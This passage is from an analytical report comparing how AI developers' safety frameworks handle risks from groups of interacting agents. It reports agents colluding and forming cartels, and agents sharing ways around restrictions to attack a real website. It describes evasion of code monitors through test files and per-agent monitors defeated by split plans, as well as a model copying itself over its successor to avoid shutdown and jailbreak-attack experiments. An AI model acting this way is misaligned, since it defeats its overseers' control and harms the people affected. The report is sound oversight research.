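Each agent's choice made some sense on its own, because asking more often improves an agent's chances if the others don't do the same, but the others did. Anthropic argues that copies of a model act more alike than people would in the same position, so where one person might make a mistake, nearly all the agents make it at once. In an early test of joint programming, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several in different runs chose the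 title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

The similarity can also undo cooperation. Anthropic had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The agents, who could talk to each other first, all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

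This gives some support to the GPT-4 system card's warning about banks that all take advice from one model. But Anthropic's experiments used identical or nearly identical agents, which makes uniform behaviour especially likely. The company expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and many will run on other companies' models.

### Do teams find more than single agents?

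In one of the study's performance tests, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were real and new. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million.

The group's advantage is smaller than it seems, because Anthropic had told the separate agents to search only the core of each project, and about half of the group's finds lay elsewhere. Within the core, the group and the separate agents found a similar number of flaws per token, but mostly different ones, with only 12 in common. The agents in the group also built their own tools and began to specialise.

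Anderson argues that a real attack would benefit more from coordination than this test suggests. An attacker with many agents can do more before the defenders respond, and one agent can tell another what kind of weakness to look for. OpenAI's agents shared methods this way when they attacked Hugging Face.

Teams did much worse when their members had to rely on one another's work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. Eighty Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code, but few became part of the game, because they often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Teams of Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts mainly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Giving the agents fixed roles, or appointing one as chief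 executive, made little difference.

The study is stronger evidence about harm between Claude agents than anything in the system cards, and Anthropic could repeat most of it for each new model. The model's card could then report the share of groups that formed a cartel alongside the BrowseComp score. Anthropic's policy does not require this, so a customer choosing between two Claude models may learn which one works faster in a team without learning which is more likely to attack another agent.

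### The team of a thousand agents

In November 2026, Anthropic described a much larger team in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). The team's 1,000 agents, running an early version of the model, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it so that a computer can check every step.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the first attempt at the formalization, which took about eleven days in August. Dozens of agents worked on it with a researcher's guidance and a platform that tracked which pieces still needed proof. Before Anthropic introduced the platform, the agents had lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

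The new team took 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing it and no special platform. One agent led and 999 helped. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the approach and 47 smaller results from the first proof to start with. The team's proof was one-seventh as long as the first one.

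The task suited a large team unusually well. People had already divided the work into steps, and a computer could check each one, so no agent had to trust another's claims. The fantasy game had neither advantage. The run is an impressive test of performance, but it doesn't show that 1,000 agents could manage a project where mistakes are hard to spot.

Martin writes that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents, and Anthropic therefore combined several. To keep the agents away from other people's systems, each one worked in its own sandbox without internet access, and its only outside connection was a gateway to the Claude model, the shared code and the database. A classifier checked every command and file change before it took effect and could block harmful ones. A second monitor reviewed all the team's actions afterwards and could catch what the classifier had missed.

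The separate sandboxes also kept agents from exhausting a shared machine. In earlier runs, about 100 agents were enough to do so, and Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs of that size. Agents with their own machines also have fewer shared resources to compete for, which removes one cause of the conflicts seen in Mythos 5.

The database served much the same purpose as the message board that OpenAI's agents had improvised, but Anthropic had provided it and knew where the agents would leave their notes, which makes monitoring easier. Easier monitoring does not by itself stop a bad idea from spreading, because all 1,000 agents could read the same database. Checking commands individually can also miss a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that follow one agent at a time fail against plans divided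 up in this way.

It is unclear whether the Fable 5.2 system card mentions the team or these controls. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the proof among the model's achievements and gives the time as 30 hours. Mowshowitz's review of the card has no heading for it, though he concentrates on what is new in the safety chapters. The controls were part of Anthropic's experiment and do not come with the model. Fable 5.2 is on general sale, so a customer could use it to build a large team without the sandboxes and the second monitor.

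## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Gemini documents

Google DeepMind's researchers have written a good deal about harm from groups of AI agents. In April 2025, they included it in one of four areas of risk from advanced AI. That December, five of them argued that the first AI with general intelligence might be a network of agents. But the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets the conditions for releasing its Gemini models, has no threshold for such a network.

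### Four versions of the framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It was the third frontier developer to adopt a safety framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis. Google DeepMind calls the framework's main capability thresholds critical capability levels.

| Version | Date | Areas with critical levels | How it treats a model that works against its overseers |
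|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research | No separate level |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research | Two "instrumental reasoning" levels |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | The same, plus harmful manipulation | The same two levels, labelled exploratory |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same as 3.0 | One tracked level |

*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA catalogue of AI policies, lists the framework's four areas. The autonomy level described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers. ARC had tested GPT-4 for much the same ability. Like OpenAI's beta framework, the autonomy level did not cover how the copies might interact.

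Version 2.0 replaced the autonomy level with deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* lists misuse and deceptive alignment as the version's two main concerns.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains five critical levels and two tracked ones. At a tracked level, a model could do significant but not severe harm.

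| Level in version 3.1 | Type | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | Critical | Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Weapons uplift | Tracked | Give the same people enough help to create a material risk of smaller attacks |
| Cyber uplift | Critical | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe harm |
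| Harmful manipulation | Critical, exploratory | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high |
| Research acceleration | Critical | Make AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically |
| Research automation | Critical | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control |

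### The instrumental reasoning levels

Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would serve a goal. Google DeepMind is concerned that a model might reason this way about its overseers. The model would need situational awareness (the ability to discover and use facts about where it is running) and stealth (the ability to get around basic checks).

A model reaches the first instrumental reasoning level when its situational awareness and stealth are good enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control without added safeguards, such as monitoring its written reasoning. At the second level, the model might succeed even if its reasoning and other outputs are monitored. For example, a coding agent with a goal its developers would not approve of might notice that a program scans its finished code for suspicious changes but never checks the test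 files. Noticing this takes situational awareness, and hiding a harmful change in a test file takes stealth.

In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), both levels were illustrative and had no criteria for deciding when the risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 made the first the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, with almost the same wording, and dropped the second.

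Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the risk that remains after safeguards. The assessment also covers high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research or building security systems. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning. It can also accept the risk without relying on safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies the risk depends on.

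This falls short of the standard for "tracked" only because the level concerns one model rather than a group. In a group, one agent could discover how the monitoring works and another could use that knowledge, so neither would need both abilities. The level also doesn't specify whether a person or an AI model reads the reasoning. If a copy of Gemini reads it, the safeguard depends on that copy reporting what it sees, and version 3.1 does not mention collusion.

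### How close the levels come to groups of agents

None of the levels in version 3.1 concerns several agents acting together. The research automation level comes close, but like Anthropic's research threshold, it measures only how much work gets done.

Another passage does mention models working together: Google DeepMind expects faster AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It concludes that a thief would gain less from stealing a single model, which weakens the case for the most expensive security measures. This reasoning about theft may well be right, but the framework's clearest reference to combined models is therefore an argument for lighter protection.

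Google DeepMind's testing rules, like OpenAI's, could cover a team of agents. The company tries to test each model with the kind of software and computing power that others are likely to add to it. If customers commonly run Gemini with eight subagents, a careful tester would too, though the result would again measure only the team's combined ability.

Version 3.1 also mentions "structural risks" as one way automated AI research could lead to severe harm. The term comes from the company's earlier research and includes interaction between AI systems, but the framework does not define it, and the glossary omits it. "Absent" is a fairer label than "discussed" for the framework's treatment of interaction, because nobody could learn from the framework that agents might harm people by interacting.

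### Structural risks in the April 2025 paper

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. It divides the risks into four areas.

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, as when a hacker uses it to attack a power station.
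- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving answers it knows to be false.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without realising it. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs repair.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from interaction between several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it.

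The last definition covers fewer cases than it seems to. The restaurant bookings described earlier fit it well, because if a thousand assistants each reserve every table in town, fixing one leaves 999 that still do it. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face as a group, but many were copies of one research model. Better training of that model, or a better sandbox, might have prevented the attack, so it would count mainly as misalignment. Collusion between a model and its monitor could also count as misalignment.

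Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment and leave structural risks and mistakes out of scope. They argue that structural risks are a much larger category, in which each risk often needs its own solution, and are harder for an AI developer to address because the solutions often require new norms or institutions. They exclude mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should make severe ones unlikely.

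The reasons are persuasive for the restaurant bookings, which a city's restaurants could stop by charging deposits, whatever Google DeepMind did, but less so for harm that arises when copies of one company's model interact. Anthropic studied price-fixing and sabotage between copies of Claude in its own laboratory, without any new institution. It is disputed whether one developer can manage the wider risks, but it can at least measure how its own agents treat each other.

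*Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a review of the paper, quotes an admission that dangerous capabilities might arise from interacting components. The paper is rated "discussed" because it names interaction between AI systems as a source of harm but reports no measurements.

### General intelligence as a network

Eight months later, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) criticised safety research for assuming that AGI will arrive as a single system. It argued that AGI might first appear in a group of agents, none of which has general intelligence by itself, and called this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. All five authors were at Google DeepMind, and one, Sébastien Krier, had also worked on the April paper.

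For example, a company might want to know whether to open a shop in Porto. One agent can search property records but can't do statistics. A second can forecast sales but can't find the data it needs. A third specialises in Portuguese employment law, and a fourth hires the other three and combines their answers. Together they can do a job that none of them could do alone. If agents can find and hire one another freely, the range of such jobs could grow without anyone training a more capable model.

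The hypothesis is an argument about what could happen, and Anthropic's experiments with teams of agents give it mixed support. The teams did best at tasks like formal proofs, where a computer can check each contribution, but much of what people mean by general intelligence involves other kinds of tasks. The agents in each team were also copies of one model, whereas the hypothesis depends on agents with complementary skills.

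A network of AI agents doesn't have to reach general intelligence to be dangerous, however. If a group could only hack, but did it much better than its members, a safety test that examined them one at a time would miss that ability. This more modest version of the hypothesis is easier to believe, and it matters most for a capability threshold.

### Sandbox economies

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents interact in "virtual agentic sandbox economies", markets partly separated from the human economy. Developers would design the markets' rules so that agents do not gain from harmful behaviour, and would add audits, reputation systems and oversight.

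*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains the idea in more detail. It classifies agent economies by whether people design them or they arise spontaneously, and by how permeable their borders are. In an impermeable economy, agents might trade with play money, and a crash would hurt nobody outside. A fully permeable economy that nobody designed would just be agents taking part in the existing human economy, which is where things are heading by default. Permeability could also vary by sector. For example, agents might have to prove themselves in an impermeable sandbox before trading shares, but not before booking haircuts.

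A market rule, such as a fee per request, could have helped with Anthropic's overloaded job queue. The agents flooded the queue because repeat requests were free. If each request had cost one cent, an agent that asked 30 times a second would have spent $1,080 an hour, and most agents would presumably have waited. A fee does less against agents that want to collude, because a cartel can afford it.

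Reputation deters cheating only if an agent keeps the same identity, and a developer can start a fresh copy under a new name in seconds. A workable system would probably have to attach the reputation to the company or person behind the agent, as credit ratings do, and would need a way to verify who that was.

Impermeable borders are also hard to maintain, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An economy of agents would have many more connections to secure than a test does, though its designers would expect the agents to communicate and could monitor the channels.

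Overseers of a network would also have to look for different warning signs. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a later proposal for governing agent economies, takes up Tomašev and colleagues' idea of watching for a cluster of agents that is consolidating into an "intelligence core". In the shop example, this might mean noticing that the same four agents now hire one another for almost every job. The proposal's own design can't do this because it monitors individual agents and pairs of agents but has no tool for analysing the whole network. It also doesn't close the gap between checking that each agent follows its rules and checking that the whole system is safe.

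### What version 3.1 took up

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework four months after the paper on distributional safety. The list of changes in this version includes the tracked levels, tighter security, more detail on risk management, a section on governance and a glossary. None of these deals with networks of agents, and the framework does not mention sandbox economies or reputation systems.

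One rule in version 3.1 conflicts directly with the December paper. If a model reaches none of the levels, Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable for release, reasoning that the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. Five of the company's researchers wrote the paper, but it doesn't bind the company, and four months is a short time to turn a hypothesis into a threshold.

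The patchwork hypothesis gives a reason to doubt that inference. Suppose a serious cyberattack requires finding a flaw, writing a program to exploit it and keeping the intrusion hidden, and that three different models can each do only one of these. Each model could stay below the cyber level while contributing something essential to the attack. Testing Gemini with subagents would catch this if all three models were copies of Gemini, but not if the other two belonged to competitors.

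Google DeepMind can't test every combination of models that customers might assemble, but it could choose a few standard combinations, just as it already chooses which software to test a model with. The framework leaves room for this, since the company promises to keep looking for new areas of risk and to consider outside research in its reviews. According to the analysis of version 3.1 mentioned earlier, the framework is an improvement overall but still relies heavily on the company's internal judgement. The company would also use that judgement to decide whether to test groups of models.

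### The Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 documents

Google DeepMind publishes the full results of its framework tests in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. The report for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, follows version 3.0 of the framework, with four areas of risk and an exploratory approach to misalignment. In the chapter on weapons, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which Gemini could give a dangerous person meaningful help. It drew on published research, case studies and surveys of experts, and acknowledged that its estimates of harm were highly uncertain. This method starts from a person who misuses a model, so it is unlikely to identify harm from interactions between agents that no one is misusing.

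Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports a result from a test with other AI systems. In Vending-Bench 2, a newer version of the vending machine simulation, the agent has to bargain with simulated suppliers, some of which try to exploit it. Gemini 3 Pro ended the simulated year with an average of $5,478, compared with $574 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This counts as "tested", but only for performance, because readers can't tell from the balance whether Gemini deceived anyone, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the Arena version.

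Google DeepMind has since released new models quickly. Its *Model cards* page dates the cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash between May and September 2026. According to their model cards, 3.7 Flash is based on 3.6 Flash (*Gemini 3.7 Flash*, 2026), which is based on 3.5 Flash (*Gemini 3.6 Flash*, 2026). Under version 3.1, a new version of a model needs another full assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety. An update could therefore make agents more combative towards each other without requiring a new assessment, if it made none of them more capable.

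Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is much broader. It has a chapter on loss of control, which covers the critical and tracked levels, and an alignment assessment, which covers cheating and agents exceeding their instructions. The company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of it. Another section covers AI control, meaning measures that limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned.

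The headings on misuse, safeguards and AI control don't mention groups of agents. This is only weak evidence that the text beneath them doesn't either, so the headings alone don't justify a grade of "absent". For example, a test of whether one copy of Argon would report another copy could easily appear under "Monitoring and Prevention".

IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that about 40 Argon agents in an outside test attacked a real institute's website and improvised a message board to share ways around its restrictions. The research company Trajectory Labs had given them an impossible task. The stealth level could register each agent's skill at evading restrictions, but it does not measure how quickly one agent's trick spreads to the rest. Google DeepMind has promised to review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds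 to think the framework inadequate. The next review is due by April 2027.

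## Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and other developers

In June 2026, Meta published a safety report on a model that answers questions with a team of agents. The company tested what the team could do and which requests it would refuse, but not how the agents affected one another. Meta's framework has one sentence on the risks that several models may create in combination, and xAI's framework has none. Microsoft, Amazon and five other developers had no threshold for interaction between agents when METR took its inventory in December 2025.

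### From catastrophic outcomes to tests at Meta

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. In both, Meta starts from an outcome it wants to prevent and works backwards. One outcome in the second version is fraud on a scale that causes many deaths or large financial losses. Meta then writes a threat scenario, which describes how an AI model could help cause the outcome. In this case, the model would choose victims, win their trust in long conversations and move the money. Meta works out which abilities this would take, such as running tens of thousands of convincing social media and financial accounts, and tests its models for them.

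This method allows scenarios with any number of agents. The victims lose their savings however many agents deceived them, and a criminal with tens of thousands of accounts would probably use many agents. Meta's loss-of-control scenarios could also include collusion. In one, an AI "disables or corrupts monitors", and if the monitor is itself an AI model, an agent could corrupt it by getting it to cooperate.

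However, the tests for that scenario involve only one model. Meta gives it a main task and a conflicting side task and checks whether it can complete both without detection. This measures whether the model can deceive a monitor that is working as intended, but not whether the monitor would help the model.

Meta also writes that it may explore how risks arise "in combination with other models, through task decomposition". In task decomposition, someone splits a harmful job into pieces that look harmless and gives them to different models. The hacking group that Anthropic exposed in 2025 did much the same with copies of Claude. Meta's framework barely rates as "discussed", because the models need not communicate if the person who split the job carries the results between them, and Meta does not commit to studying the risk.

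Meta also lists AI that coordinates "drone swarms or distributed robotic systems" among the dangers it does not yet know how to measure. It suggests first testing whether a model can land one simulated drone on a particular piece of furniture. This is a sensible way to rule the danger out, since a model that fails can hardly direct a swarm, but one that passes might still be unable to coordinate hundreds of drones.

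Collusion against oversight might qualify for inclusion more easily under Meta's framework than under OpenAI's. Meta's criteria for including a risk are much the same as OpenAI's, but they omit the one that collusion failed to meet at OpenAI, which requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Meta instead requires only a scenario that someone can simulate, and Anthropic has already simulated one in which a monitor might cover for a copy of itself.

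### What changed in April 2026

The 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and version 2 added loss of control. Meta also lowered the bar for calling a model dangerous. Previously, a model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning it was the essential, controlling factor. Now it usually only has to "substantially contribute", meaning it is a material factor. The new threshold is much better suited to harm involving several models. If an attacker used three models for three parts of an attack, each could be a material factor, but it would be hard to call any of them the controlling one.

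At the same time, Meta relaxed its response to a model reaching a threshold. The 2025 framework called for stopping development at the critical level and not releasing a model at the high level. Version 2 lets Meta proceed at both levels once safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as "more rigorous", which is fair for the range of risks covered but less so for the consequences of reaching a threshold. The framework's change log lists the new measures without giving reasons.

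Version 2 also gives examples of limits on a model's behavior rather than its capabilities. A sufficiently capable model should be honest at least 40% of the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. It should act harmfully at most 50% of the time on Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether an agent will do harm to reach its goal or avoid being replaced. Muse Spark, Meta's first model under version 2, scored 47.7% on Agentic Misalignment, narrowly passing.

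These limits are lax and apply to one model at a time, but they show that a framework can set a maximum rate of bad behaviour. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set one for agents in groups. Meta could set a similar limit on how often a monitor covers for another copy of itself.

### Muse Spark among other models

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, describes an experiment in which Muse Spark, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held 250 anonymous group discussions on 50 topics. After five rounds, each model ranked the other three as conversation partners. Claude came first with an average rank of 1.47, followed by GPT-5.4 at 1.82, Muse Spark at 2.20 and Gemini at 2.51. All four models ranked the others in the same order.

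The experiment counts as "tested" only for performance, because a popular conversation partner may still be harmful. The models' comments are more informative than the ranking. They praised Muse Spark's vivid metaphors and willingness to revise its position, but noted that it tended to build on others' ideas without offering independent criticism. That could be a weakness in a team where only one agent knows an important fact, as in Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment. Meta could test this by giving the four models such a problem.

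Meta also repeated Anthropic's experiment in which two copies of a model talk freely. In 100 runs of up to 30 turns, the copies usually began by writing fiction together and ended by repeating nearly the same text to each other, sometimes only "Right here." or "enough". They almost never disagreed for long. Like Anthropic's experiment with Claude Opus 4, Meta's does not measure performance or harm.

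Meta did measure harm in another test, where an AI attacker tried to persuade other models to help with harmful requests, such as instructions for stealing a car. Meta built the attacker from a version of Muse Spark that had no refusal training. The attacker had up to five turns per conversation and learned from its failures. Meta used it last in a series of increasingly strong attacks, and by the end Muse Spark had complied with 44.6% of the 202 requests. The figure was 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

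Like OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, this experiment counts as "tested" for harm only in the narrow case of one hostile agent attacking another. It also sets a useful precedent for studying agents from different companies together. Meta coordinated with the providers of rival models to switch off optional safety filters, so commercial secrecy did not prevent the experiment.

Apollo Research tested how Muse Spark would treat a successor, much as it had with OpenAI's o1. Muse Spark discovered that its developers planned to shut it down and that a replacement was already running on another server. When strongly instructed to pursue its goal, it often copied itself to that server and replaced the other model. As in the o1 test, the successor could not respond. Meta considers the scenario too simple and artificial to provide much evidence about real risk.

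### A safety report for a team of agents

Meta released Muse Spark Contemplating in June 2026. It uses the same underlying model but has several agents work on a hard question before it answers. Under version 2 of the framework, Meta must publish a new report if it changes a released model in ways that materially increase dangerous abilities. Meta lists new software for running the model as an agent as one example of such a change. A multi-agent mode can therefore require a separate assessment even if the model stays the same.

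Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the team with the ordinary model.

| What Meta measured | Muse Spark | Contemplating |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology requests refused | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Dangerous chemistry requests refused | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Honesty under pressure to lie (MASK) | 89.1% | 82.5% |
| Harmful hacking requests that at least one attack got through | 9.0% | 7.2% |
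| Correct answers about faulty laboratory instructions | 87.3% | 93.7% |

The team of agents was better at laboratory problems and slightly less honest. Meta suggests that the drop in honesty may come from the product's standing instructions to the model, which the earlier test of Muse Spark did not include. That is plausible, but the agents may also have influenced one another. To separate the two explanations, Meta could test the ordinary model with the same instructions.

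Meta evaluated the team as "a single model configuration", so its scores describe the team's combined answers. In a test for deliberate underperformance, Meta also read the written reasoning, but it reports nothing about how the agents responded to one another. If one agent recognised a request as dangerous and the others overrode it, the refusal rate would include the outcome but would not show the disagreement. The report therefore rates as "tested" for performance. It usefully covers harm the team might do to people, but not harm that arises between the agents.

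Meta also tested whether agents working together would make Muse Spark better at hacking. It used some of its hardest hacking challenges, with budgets of $10 to $500 per challenge. At every budget, separate attempts by the ordinary model succeeded more often than a set-up similar to Contemplating. This is probably because a challenge needs only one success, which is easy to recognise, so the money is better spent on more attempts.

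Meta concluded that its earlier tests of the single model gave a cautious upper estimate of what the team could do. This conclusion is reasonable for short challenges and this kind of team, but the tests are weaker evidence about agents that share discoveries over several days, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Meta also did not repeat its tests of whether the model could evade a monitor, because Contemplating was available only as a chatbot without the tools evasion would require.

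That reasoning did not apply to the next release. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers a model that outside developers can build into their own agents. Its score on Agentic Misalignment improved from 47.7% to 1.1%, but Meta could no longer rule out that the model's hacking ability was high before safeguards. Meta advises customers to limit which tools their agents can use and to isolate the agents' workspaces, which would also reduce unwanted contact between agents.

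Muse, the personal agent that Meta introduced in September, has a separate safeguard called Sentinel. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can propose an action, but Sentinel decides whether to allow it, block it or ask the user. If another company's agent persuades Muse to propose a bad purchase, Sentinel could still block the payment. The safeguard depends partly on users paying attention, and Meta's executives acknowledge that people who must approve every small step start to do so by reflex.

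### xAI and the individual model

xAI, the developer of Grok, divided its framework into two kinds of danger from the start. In a draft from February, xAI (2025) distinguished malicious use, in which a person uses the AI to do harm, from loss of control. The company kept this division in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which it published that August.

Some harm between agents fits neither category. If two shops' pricing agents learn to keep prices high, the owners may have no bad intentions and can still switch their agents off.

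xAI's August framework set numerical limits, which is unusual. According to the essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK. The essay argues that meeting these limits is almost no evidence of safety. It seems right about the second limit, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass.

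xAI also played down the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for coding agents, because it did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. The framework contained no such exception. Honesty matters in a coding agent too, particularly if it works as a subagent, because the orchestrator relies on its reports. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also points out that xAI did not mention models it uses internally. OpenAI's agents were in internal use when they attacked Hugging Face.

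At the end of December, xAI (2025) revised the framework to take account of California's new law but kept the two categories. The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June. It drops the two numerical limits and has four risk domains: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These domains follow the European Union's code of practice, but the framework does not name interaction between AI systems, as the code does.

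xAI writes that its testing "focuses on individual model behaviors", which it sorts into three groups:

- how easily people can abuse the model, for example with jailbreaks
- worrying tendencies, such as deceiving the user
- abilities with harmful uses, such as hacking

The company tests agents in sandboxes, but the June 2026 version does not contain the terms "multi-agent", "subagent", "swarm" or "collusion", or describe interaction between agents in other words. Its rating is "absent".

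This focus fits poorly with Grok 4 Heavy, an xAI product that runs several agents at once. The framework does not specify whether xAI tests the group of agents or only the model behind it. Meta's figures suggest that the choice can matter, since its group of agents did better on laboratory problems than the single model. xAI may run extra tests if a new use of a model materially increases risk, and a mode with several agents could qualify. But xAI itself decides whether it does, and the framework does not commit the company to running the tests.

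### The other published frameworks

The table lists the remaining developers in METR's inventory. The fourth column records whether METR found a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Such a plan is relevant because a model may achieve more in a team than alone.

| Developer | Policy | Main risk areas | Plan to test full ability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Yes | Not tracked |
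| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Yes | Not tracked |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological threats, cyberattacks | Yes | Not tracked |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, unlawful discrimination | No | Not tracked |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malicious use, harmful outputs | No | Not tracked |
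| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control, misuse | No | Not tracked |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyberattacks, AI research, self-replication, biological weapons | No | Not tracked |

The grades describe the policies as of December 2025. An inventory of main risks can rule out the grade "tracked" but cannot distinguish "absent" from "discussed". Mistral, a French developer, is not among the twelve companies in the inventory.

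Microsoft's updated policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), includes thresholds for loss of control as well as for the three areas in the table. It shares its name with OpenAI's companion document.

Magic is concerned with models' ability to spread on their own, which ARC tested for in GPT-4. NVIDIA bases its risk categories partly on a model's autonomy. An orchestrator that runs for days without supervision should therefore rate as riskier than a chatbot, because of its autonomy rather than its interaction with other agents.

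NVIDIA and Cohere also differ from most of the others in covering more than catastrophes. Cohere's policy includes insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are everyday problems for the businesses that buy its models. This broader scope could make it easier to add conflict between agents. Business customers would want to know, for example, if a purchasing agent might cheat a supplier's agent.

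The gap may be partly due to how companies look for risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on identifying previously unknown risks, because they work from fixed categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and have no defined process for noticing new ones.

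The scores measure only companies' written promises, and they predate the second version of Meta's framework. Meta now plans regular workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and it counts serious incidents and near misses among its sources. The attack on Hugging Face would be an obvious case to discuss before Meta's next framework review, due by April 2027.

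## Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and its tests for collusion

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, treats collusion between agents as a separate risk area, which none of the companies covered so far does. In 2025 it tested 18 models in a simulated fraud ring and found that one model's agents cheated more than twice as many victims when they could work together. But its framework sets no threshold for collusion, so it doesn't require any action after a bad result.

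### Green, yellow and red zones

The laboratory wrote its framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and published the first version in July 2025. A technical report from the same month, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applies the framework to models from seven developers.

The framework sorts models into three zones. A model in the green zone is safe enough for ordinary release with continuous monitoring. A model that crosses a yellow line, an early warning sign, needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a developer whose model crosses one should suspend its development, its release or both until the risk has fallen. The laboratory draws these lines by considering where people would use the model, who or what might cause harm, and what the model would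 need to be able to do for that harm to occur.

The report covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, AI research outside human control, self-replication and collusion. No model crossed a red line. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and a few were in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication.

Some of the yellow lines are numerical thresholds. In the self-replication test, an agent runs a busy online service and can start copies of itself to handle the load. The laboratory gives each model a safety score based on how often it copies itself and how many unnecessary copies it makes, and suggests a warning for scores below 0.4. Several of Alibaba's Qwen models scored below this threshold.

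All the models in the report belong to other organisations, so the laboratory can only recommend what their developers should do. A developer that adopted the framework for its own models would be committing itself to do whatever the framework required.

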